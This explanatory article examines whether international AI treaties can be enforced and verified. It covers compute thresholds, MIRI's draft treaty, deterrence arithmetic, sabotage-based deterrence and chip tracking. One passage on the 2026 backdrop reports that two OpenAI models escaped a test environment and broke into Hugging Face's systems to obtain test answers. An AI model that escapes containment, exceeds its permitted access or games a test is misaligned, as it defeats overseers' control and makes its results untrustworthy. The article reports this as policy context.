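# Can international AI treaties be enforced, and should AI laboratories pay for verification?

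## What would an AI treaty limit, and why is its enforcement in dispute?

An AI treaty is a binding agreement between states that limits the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) or sets conditions on it. No such treaty exists as of early December 2026. Proposals range from a promise to warn other governments before starting a very large project to a worldwide ban on building machines smarter than people. Most of the vocabulary used to discuss AI treaties comes from nuclear and chemical arms control.

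A state is in compliance if it does what it promised. Verification is gathering and judging evidence of whether it does. Enforcement is whatever the other parties do to deter, stop or punish a violation. Verification and enforcement are often confused, and North Korea shows why they should be kept distinct. It had joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in which most of the world's states promise not to acquire such weapons. Foreign intelligence pointed to plutonium production that North Korea had not declared, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, demanded a special inspection. Other governments therefore knew about the violation, but North Korea later withdrew from the treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and continued its programme under United Nations sanctions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede in *An International Agreement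 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that these penalties did not stop the programme. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to forbid superintelligence, and their paper contains a full draft treaty.

Enforcement also depends on whether states want an agreement. Better inspectors can't help enforce a treaty that nobody has signed, and a fair amount of the scepticism about enforcing AI treaties seems to be doubt that the United States and China would ever sign one.

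### Why the proposals fasten on chips

Companies train an AI model by having computers adjust billions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve. Running the finished model, to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Both take compute, meaning specialised chips and the work they do. The size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (ten trillion trillion). By 2025, about 30 models had passed that mark, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

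Scher and colleagues would prefer a treaty that limits what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. They would instead limit the number of computing operations used in training, which an inspector can estimate from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran.

Chips also suit inspection because they are physical objects. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced processors inside them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to fabricate those processors, and two or three firms dominate production of the special memory. Large numbers of chips are hard to hide when running because they use so much power. One H100, the NVIDIA chip that serves as the common unit of measurement, draws 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American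 home. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of them needs about as much power as a small city, and satellites can see the transmission lines that supply it.

An H100 running at half its peak 8-bit speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen of them need about 630,000 seconds, or roughly a week, to reach 10²² FLOP. The table repeats this calculation for larger clusters and includes Scher and colleagues' judgement of how hard each size is to find.

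| H100 chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours | easy |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | probably easy |
| 1,000 | under 3 hours | 12 days | unclear |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | perhaps quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | challenging |

Data centres small enough to be hard to find would also be slow to break a limit, which makes a treaty easier to enforce. But a large data centre (top row) could break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in an afternoon, so yearly inspections there would be nearly useless and monitoring would have to be continuous.

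Controlling AI through chips has some weaknesses. China is building its own supply chain, outside the bottlenecks, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country. The larger problem is that developers keep finding more efficient methods, so the FLOP needed for a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, which sixteen chips could supply in a week. A treaty that only counted chips would slowly stop working, which is the main reason the strictest proposal also limits research.

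### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI published its draft in November 2025. A 2026 conference version by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, with the same title, keeps the main thresholds. The draft is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. In practice, it defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt might last decades.

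Training runs below 10²² FLOP would remain free of oversight. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to report the run in advance, open its code and data to supervised review, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The parties would ban training above 10²⁴. Further training of existing models would have a lower ceiling, 10²³, because many of those models are already public and no one can recall them.

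The ceiling for new models is less than a tenth of the computing power used to train GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, used about three times the permitted amount. The ceiling is deliberately low, partly because nobody knows how much computing power it takes to train a dangerous model, and partly to allow for better algorithms that would need less of it. Laboratories could keep running their existing models under supervision, but they could not train successors by anything like current methods.

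States would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) and move it into a declared facility. They would hand over a register of the chips' locations, quantities and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and approval. Owners could keep their property and use it for permitted work, but if monitors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch it off. Chip factories would have to accept monitoring or stop making AI chips.

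The research limits cover methods that make general-purpose models much stronger or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training over scattered computers, and better AI chips. A technical body would classify such work as either "controlled", which governments would monitor, or "banned". Research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. The research limits are probably the hardest part of the draft to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough that inspectors could interview many of them and track where they work. But they admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice.

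Events since 2025 have also weakened the draft's assumption that monitoring would be easier because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do much AI research themselves. By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was writing that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had become the main driver of progress, a change that *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) dates to roughly that summer. If he is right, a ban on large training runs would not stop finished models from inventing better algorithms by inference, and inspectors would learn less than they used to from counting human researchers.

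The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first two members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. They would lead because competitors would take longer to catch up if both paused. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused and nobody else did, the next competitor might need a couple of years.

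The draft treaty sets out escalating responses to violations. A government that suspects a violation sends an inquiry, which the other side must acknowledge within 36 hours and answer with an explanation within five days. If the council finds a breach, it can impose extra monitoring, demand that the offender give up hardware, or call for sanctions. States can also restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. The final step is force, which could mean sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, or a military strike on a data centre. Parties would agree in advance not to treat a strike as aggression if it was necessary, proportionate and aimed only at stopping the dangerous project. The inquiries and the council's findings would apply only among the parties, but the parties could also use trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and force against countries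 outside the treaty.

A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, needs the council's approval by consensus, so China could veto a visit to a Chinese site and the United States a visit to an American one. Read literally, the same rule would let either country block a finding against itself. To address this, the draft has each country run its own intelligence effort and lets any party take protective action by itself on credible evidence. Enforcement between the two countries that matter most therefore ultimately depends on one nuclear power threatening the other's data centres.

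A state could legally leave with twelve months' notice, but it would have to spend that year surrendering or disabling its chip clusters and chip-making equipment. A state that wanted to leave in order to build superintelligence seems unlikely to comply, and the drafters mention North Korea in this context. They also say that the political will for the agreement does not exist.

### Milder bargains

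A treaty could require less than this. MIRI outlines less demanding stages that would come before verified limits, beginning with a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Later, the two governments would open secure channels between senior officials, disclose the purpose and hardware of their most consequential systems, and notify each other before major training runs.

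A mutual notice agreement lets everyone keep training. A state gives up little by complying and gains little by cheating, so the agreement is easier to keep. But it also provides less safety, because a government that learns of an alarming project in advance has no agreed right to stop it.

Amodei's "pacing" means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without halting training, so that companies have time to make each model safe and outsiders have time to confirm that it is. A pacing treaty would have to define a permitted speed, which may be harder to define than a ceiling.

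### How the question became pressing in 2026

On 4 June Anthropic called for the option of a verifiable pause in AI development. In its research, the company argued that its Claude models already wrote most of the code added to its codebase, and that the world had no tools for deliberately slowing this trend if it kept compounding. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes this as an early alarm.

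A security breach in July made the worry more concrete. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to a test they were taking. On 28 July the statement "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, and more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. "Pacing the Frontier" said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the whole frontier and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them, but it did not ask any company to slow down.

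Amodei's essay followed on 12 September, and leaders of rival companies said they agreed with it. He proposes three steps. The first is to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", and Amodei stresses how hard it would be to verify compliance. He had dismissed earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak to learn much from, but he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On 23 September the UN Security Council held a briefing on the subject.

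The debate then turned to what to limit. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The Next Web reported the plan in "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (November 2026). The suggested measure was perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier", which included Anthropic's figures and an offer to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. This is a problem for a treaty because a rival government will look for ways to game the measure, whereas FLOP at least leave evidence in hardware and electricity bills.

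### Where the US-China talks stand

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to a new round of AI safety talks (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, the two sides announced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The American statement calls AI "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it, while the Chinese statement calls it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). According to the White House, however, both leaders had agreed on Trump's term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

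Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It also reports the plans Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out on 10 November, under which the two sides would compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the plans include no commitment to slow development. A week later, it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

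Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The clearest result was an understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described the understanding on television the next day. He said that competition would not affect it, and that America's best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for its laboratories to stay ahead. Bessent, who was part of the delegation, gave a narrower account of the outcome than BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*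 (2026). Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The next meeting is due in Miami in mid-December.

The two countries have a promise about military use and a channel for incidents, which together cover part of each of MIRI's first two stages. The announced terms don't require notice of training runs or declarations of data centres, and they don't limit anything a laboratory does, so there is currently very little to verify.

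### Who should build the tools

Some of the doubt about enforcement concerns China, and some concerns what Washington itself wants. Washington's power over American companies is less in doubt. In the two months before the July letter, Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. The U.S. government could therefore presumably enforce a treaty at home, but existing tools would not let it verify that the other side was doing the same.

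"Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support the development of those tools. MIRI's draft would also have states pay most of the cost. Contributions from the council's members would fund the coalition's regular budget, and its technical body would lead the research on verification. Experts whom Nolan consulted explained the preference for government by saying that no company can credibly slow down alone, so the companies want a neutral party with state backing to hold all of them to the same rules at the same time.

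Others say the companies should pay for the tools themselves and start now. Their main reason is timing. The administration that the letter appeals to opposes global rules, and the work is slow whoever commissions it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could reliably report on their own use even while a capable state that holds them tries to break the mechanism.

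## What would make a state keep to an AI treaty?

Verification deters a state from breaking an AI treaty only if the state expects to lose more by getting caught than it hopes to gain by getting away with it. The state has to guess at that loss before it cheats, because a rival government that catches it would still have to decide how to respond. Many critics think a state close to very powerful AI would never expect the loss to outweigh the gain.

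### Why critics expect cheating

Two countries in an AI race face something like a prisoner's dilemma. Both might prefer that everyone slow down, but each does worst if it slows down alone. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the idea to both companies and countries. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that distrust creates the same problem. If Beijing restrains its developers but believes that American laboratories are secretly advancing, it has a strong reason to defect, and Washington has the same reason if the roles are reversed.

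Courts and police can hold competitors to a deal within a country, but nobody does this for states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject a voluntary moratorium in *Superintelligence Strategy* largely for that reason, writing that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged." (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google.) The paper argues that militaries want the hazardous capabilities, such as hacking, that a moratorium would forbid, so each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on with its own work.

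The gain from cheating may also be unusually large. A country that falls behind in tanks or missiles can often catch up, but AI systems can help to build better AI systems, so a small lead in AI might grow. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a first mover's advantage could last for years or even indefinitely. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the expectation of such a lead is what would drive an all-out race. A government can also overestimate the gain and cheat because of that mistake.

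Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that a lead in AI would be so decisive. They think China is close behind and could probably steal an American model. Nuclear weapons might also survive an AI-enabled attack, which would let even a country far behind in AI retaliate.

A state could also keep to the treaty while it suits them, use the time to prepare, and then legally withdraw when it sees an opening. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* makes a similar objection to a freeze, which is that each party gives up an advantage today on faith that its rivals are doing the same. It favors government control of the most dangerous uses of AI instead.

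Finally, the violator may be too powerful to punish. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses nuclear non-proliferation as a model, where inspectors report violations and the UN Security Council can impose sanctions. But the United States and China can each veto any Security Council action against them. Both also have nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a Chinese leader would have to consider that before attacking an American data centre.

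Whether the two governments would want an enforceable treaty has to be judged separately, since none of these arguments shows that they wouldn't. Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as "fearmongering", and that Trump has indicated he isn't interested. Singer thinks China's position could change if Chinese companies start to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

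### When does cheating pay?

The basic logic of deterrence fits in one line of algebra. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats and nobody catches it in time. If the others do catch it in time, it loses that gain and pays a penalty S. Let p be the chance of timely detection, and count compliance as zero. On average, cheating is then worth

(1 − p) × G − p × S

and this is negative whenever p is greater than G/(G + S).

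If a state would gain 10 units by violating the treaty and the penalty is 1, the chance of timely detection has to exceed 10/11, or about 0.91. A penalty of 5 lowers the requirement to 0.67, and a penalty of 20 lowers it to 0.33. Severe penalties can therefore make up for mediocre detection. But a discovery isn't timely if inspectors find a forbidden training run after the model is finished and in use, because the violator already has what it wanted.

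Enormous penalties would discourage cheating, but they would also increase the expected loss to honest states, because inspectors make mistakes. If an honest state has a chance f of being punished anyway, it loses f × S on average by complying, and p now has to exceed (G + f × S)/(G + S). The table keeps the gain at 10 and shows what happens if one honest member in ten is punished by mistake.

| Penalty S | Needed p, no false accusations | Needed p, one in ten falsely accused | Average loss to an honest member |
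|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 10 |

In the bottom row, even poor detection deters cheating. But an honest member expects to lose 10, as much as a successful cheat would gain, so a state would join only if membership were worth more than that to it. Heavy penalties that keep members honest therefore also keep other states from joining. Better detection avoids this trade-off, which is a decent argument for spending money on it.

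A bigger problem is that the gain, G, may have no sensible upper limit. If the gain is 1,000 and the worst available penalty is 20, the chance of timely detection has to exceed 0.98. If the gain is the kind of dominance that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, success would also protect the violator from punishment afterwards. No penalty could offset such a gain, so the other states would have to prevent the violation from succeeding.

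But G, the expected gain from cheating, can be small or negative. Scher (2025) says in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the MIRI draft, that unlike nuclear weapons, a superintelligence nobody can control would kill the people who built it too. Suppose a leader values success at 10, thinks there is a 20 percent chance of losing control, and values that outcome at −40. The expected gain from cheating is then 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40, which is zero, so hardly any enforcement is needed.

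Whether a state keeps to an AI treaty depends a lot on how dangerous its leaders believe AI is. Wagman is fairly hopeful that Washington and Beijing could agree on which catastrophes to avoid, even if they agree on little else. Hendrycks and colleagues are more pessimistic, and expect that officials who fear losing to a rival might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI.

### "After detection, what?"

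Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that arms controllers were paying too much attention to p, the probability of detection. In his 1960 RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, he argued that the risk of detection won't deter a violator unless it also fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He developed the argument in "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. The negotiations of the time concerned a ban on nuclear tests, and most of the debate was about whether instruments could detect a secret explosion. Iklé asked what anyone would do after detecting one.

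*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reviews Iklé's answers. Iklé had little faith in world opinion because "memory is so short". He expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. He also thought sanctions would be hard to keep up, since the injured country would have other business with the violator and might not want to spoil it over something already done. International organisations could help to sustain the will to punish, but a clever violator could exploit their weaknesses.

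That left military measures, which Iklé divided into two kinds. Restorative measures put the injured country back where it would have been without the treaty, for example by resuming its own tests. Punitive measures add new military spending that leaves the violator worse off than if it had never cheated. Restoration is a poor deterrent because the cheater either gets ahead or ends up level, a view Iklé described as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the formula above, pure restoration means S = 0, so p would have to exceed 1, and even certain detection wouldn't give the violator a reason to comply.

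Punishment deters better, but it is also hard on the injured country. Iklé thought that country would have to show in advance that it was ready to bear a heavier defence burden and risk a sharper arms race. A violator may well doubt this, which also lowers p. If inspectors are certain to catch a violation but the other governments act only half the time, the effective value of p, the probability that cheating is punished, is 0.5. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 5, a violator can still expect to benefit from cheating.

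Iklé meant his question seriously, but Roberts notes that opponents of arms control often treat it as rhetorical. Roberts adds that most members of a treaty may not feel threatened by a particular violation, a difficulty that has grown as treaties gained members. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. An AI treaty might do better if governments believed that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. If they didn't believe it, enforcing the treaty would mean risking their trade with the United States or China over a technical breach on another continent.

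The imbalance Iklé complained of persists. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a long report on how the United States and China could check on each other, explicitly leaves enforcement out of its scope. That is a reasonable way to divide up research, but someone still needs to study enforcement.

### Do most states comply anyway?

Some scholars of international law think governments seldom break treaties through calculated cheating. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in "On Compliance" (1993) and *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that states negotiate treaties that suit their interests and then generally intend to comply. When states fall short, they thought, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, the state lacks money or administrative capacity, or circumstances changed after it signed. Punishment does little to fix these problems, so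 they recommended "management" instead: open reporting, help for struggling states, and talks to settle what the rules mean. They also thought sanctions cost too much and were used too rarely for a treaty to depend mainly on them.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in "Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" (1996). They accepted that compliance is high but thought this proved very little, because states mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They called a treaty deep if it moves states far from what they would otherwise do. A deeper treaty gives each party more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement. We therefore can't tell from a good record under shallow treaties how the same states would behave under a deep one.

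The reply seems right about a halt to frontier training, which would be about as deep as treaties get, but it matters much less for a promise to notify other governments of large training runs. If a state gains only 0.5 by secretly breaking that promise, a penalty of 1 is enough to deter it at a detection rate of 0.33. If the gain is 10, deterring it at the same detection rate takes a penalty of 20. Good management might well be enough to sustain milder agreements.

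Even a deep AI treaty would produce many of the innocent failures Chayes and Chayes had in mind. A government may not know about every cluster of chips on its territory, and a company may break the rules without telling anyone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) asks how outsiders could tell whether a cloud provider or its customer is to blame for a violation, and whether the government is behind it. It suggests requiring providers and host governments to report violations, since they should notice them sooner than an international inspector would. A government that failed to report a large violation would then look less innocent.

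It also suggests responding to ambiguous evidence in steps. Inspectors would ask for clarification, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks at the suspected site. After that, they could demand a temporary shutdown of particular clusters or impose partial penalties. The early steps are management and the later ones are enforcement, so a treaty can draw on both schools. Small penalties also do less damage if the accusation is false.

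The MIRI draft has a similar procedure with a shorter deadline. Scher and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused state ten days to answer a request for clarification. They allow five days and think even that may be too long. The short deadline is meant to persuade worried governments to wait for a ruling before they act alone, but the drafters accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security.

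### What the other side can do

The obvious response to a violation is for the other states to stop complying too. The simpler type of agreement in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) relies on this response. States would build verification features into many of their data-centre chips and use them to show that they were following agreed norms. If one state stopped, the others would retaliate, probably by ending their own verification and compliance.

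Reciprocal withdrawal is easy to carry out, and the threat is believable because a state that feels cheated will want to withdraw anyway. But it is a restorative measure in Iklé's sense. It punishes a violator only if that state valued the agreement more than the race, and it gives up the safety that the treaty was meant to provide. If the parties signed because they feared losing control of AI, they would be punishing one reckless project by starting reckless projects of their own.

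Export controls on chips target the violator's ability to continue more directly. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes them as a fallback if either country refuses inspections or later revokes access, since the supply chain is fragile enough for either to disrupt. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so it can't threaten to impose those same restrictions, though offering to lift them might work as a reward. Each restriction also gives China another reason to build its own supply chain, and once it has one, the threat will be much weaker.

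*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* goes further and considers chips that need a renewable licence to keep working, or that switch themselves off after exceeding a FLOP limit. The penalty would be quick and nearly automatic, which would address Iklé's worry about political will. But a major power seems unlikely to fill its data centres with chips that foreigners could disable unless it had similar control over theirs.

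Any large economy can impose broader trade sanctions, but they cost both sides. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) want the United States to be ready to threaten "trade throttling" to get an agreement. They think China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. That is a problem for enforcement as well as negotiation, because a country that signs under pressure and stays behind has a lasting reason to cheat, which sanctions would have to outweigh. Iklé's remark about adventurous violators applies here too, since a government willing to gamble on superintelligence probably isn't cautious.

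### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose to deter dangerous projects by threatening to sabotage them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side dared launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return. They argue that states have a strong reason to stop a rival's project before it finishes, because the rival may dominate everyone else if it succeeds and endanger everyone if it loses control of the project. States also have the means, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. The authors think this deterrence already exists by default, and that states mainly have to recognise and maintain it.

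The response would escalate in stages, starting with spying on a company's messages and staff. Next would come covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often, which a developer might mistake for ordinary bugs. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants would follow, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Moving a data centre underground would take three to five times as long as an ordinary build and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. Under this proposal, governments would discuss the stages openly, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war, and would build data centres far from cities.

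Although MAIM needs no treaty, it could support one. A state that fears sabotage has a reason to let inspectors in, because inspectors can confirm that a data centre is only serving a chatbot. The authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand this transparency from each other.

In RAND's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that stopping an AI project leaves a state about as badly off as having a rival destroy it, since the state loses the project either way. In the terms used above, sabotage sets S close to zero, so a state might as well continue the project and risk sabotage.

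In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. The state has to spend heavily to protect its project, which leaves less for research, and if it ignores each warning, it reveals its intentions to everyone. They also stress that MAIM depends on stopping a project early, not on revenge. If rivals were nearly certain to detect a dangerous project and nearly certain to disable it, p would be close to 1 and the size of the penalty would hardly matter. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether rivals could detect and disable projects that reliably.

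AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that deterrence would work. Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but better algorithms can matter as much, and DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. A state might miss a rival's superintelligence project, or mistake preparations for a national cloud service for one and attack without cause. Each side knows that the other could make these mistakes, and a state that expects an attack may attack first.

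Wildeford and Delaney make a related objection to red lines, which is that AI improves by small steps and it isn't obvious which one should trigger a strike, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Training AI is also considered normal business today, while firing missiles at data centres is not. A strike might fail, because the owner could rebuild or move the training elsewhere, and it could provoke retaliation, possibly with nuclear weapons.

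Hendrycks and Khoja answer that some vagueness about red lines is fine. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold. They do offer one red line, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research fully autonomously. They cite projections that such a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, and they think this would give rivals time to notice and act.

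That red line was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and there may be no single day on which "AI-assisted" research becomes "fully autonomous" research. An intelligence agency would probably find the change even harder to date than the company's own managers. Hendrycks and Khoja have a better reply on escalation, which is that poor visibility and fear of a sudden breakthrough would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, even if nobody had written a theory of sabotage. As a way of enforcing a treaty between nuclear powers, though, MAIM looks most plausible at its lower levels of escalation, where an attack does limited damage and leaves room to talk.

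Other RAND researchers would rather reduce the fear than organise the threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller likewise want to make the AI ecosystem more resilient. If a country could withstand a rival's breakthrough, the breakthrough would be worth less to the rival, so resilience lowers G rather than changing S.

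### Can an agreement hold without trust?

Supporters of a treaty often reply that it would not require trust. *If you can't trust then verify* points to nuclear inspections, which sustained a treaty between governments that deeply distrusted each other. Wagman admits that perfect verification is impossible, and aims only to make cheating detectable and its consequences severe enough that complying is the rational choice. She would have the parties agree on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and on which development steps to slow or stop when those signs appear.

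If each side can resume development quickly when an agreement fails, a violator gains only a short head start, and the others risk little by signing. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* suggests presenting a phased slowdown as a reciprocal arms-control measure, under which nobody would have to stop alone. Laboratories that had only slowed down would also find it easier to speed up again than laboratories that had shut down.

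Suppose it takes a month to detect a violation and another month for the other side to get back to full speed. The violator gains two months. If China is six months behind and cheats, the gap shrinks to four months, and the United States still leads. If the United States cheats, its lead grows to eight months. Either outcome hurts the other side, but neither seems likely to give the violator world domination. Ordinary penalties could match a gain of that size.

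The calculation assumes that AI progresses at a steady speed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider a case in which automated research makes progress ten times faster. If the violator reached that point immediately, its two months would produce twenty months of ordinary progress. The reply is therefore much stronger for a treaty that takes effect before AI research is automated, or that forbids automating it.

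A state that can resume AI development quickly if others cheat can also cheat quickly itself. Nuclear negotiators use "breakout time" for how long a state would need to get from permitted activities to a bomb, and *AI breakout time* uses the same idea as the basis for an enforceable pause. The limit could be the current frontier, a dangerous capability, or the number of chips one owner may hold. Companies that are behind might be allowed to catch up first, which could make a deal easier for China to accept. But a laboratory that keeps its chips connected and its researchers together can resume or cheat within weeks. MIRI's draft is meant to make breakout slow by moving chips into monitored facilities and restricting research. That makes a violation easier to stop, but if the other states fail to stop it, a state that complied will also be slow to resume its own development.

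## How could compliance be checked?

To check compliance with an AI treaty, inspectors would have to find the chips that could be used to violate it, then determine what they were being used for. A violator would exploit whichever task the inspectors do worse, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates the chance of catching a violation as roughly the chance of catching it at the system's weakest point.

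### Finding the chips

Chips are easiest to count at the factory. TSMC fabricates most of the processors and dominates the advanced packaging that joins them to their memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could check the factories' output against sales records, then follow each new chip until it is installed in a declared data centre. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect this to be enough to control new chips, because governments could halt production at the few factories if tracking failed.

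Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. Epoch attributes another 1.1 million to China in general and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that around a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. Knowing who owns the chips also isn't enough to locate them. Epoch has identified the buildings that house about 15 percent of the total, though it only looked for large ones.

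A treaty would first require each state to declare its data centres and chips. Declarations help because an undeclared data centre would violate the treaty whatever it was running, so nobody would have to prove that it had trained a forbidden model. Inspectors would visit the declared sites to count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. MIRI thinks these inspections could start almost immediately with current technology.

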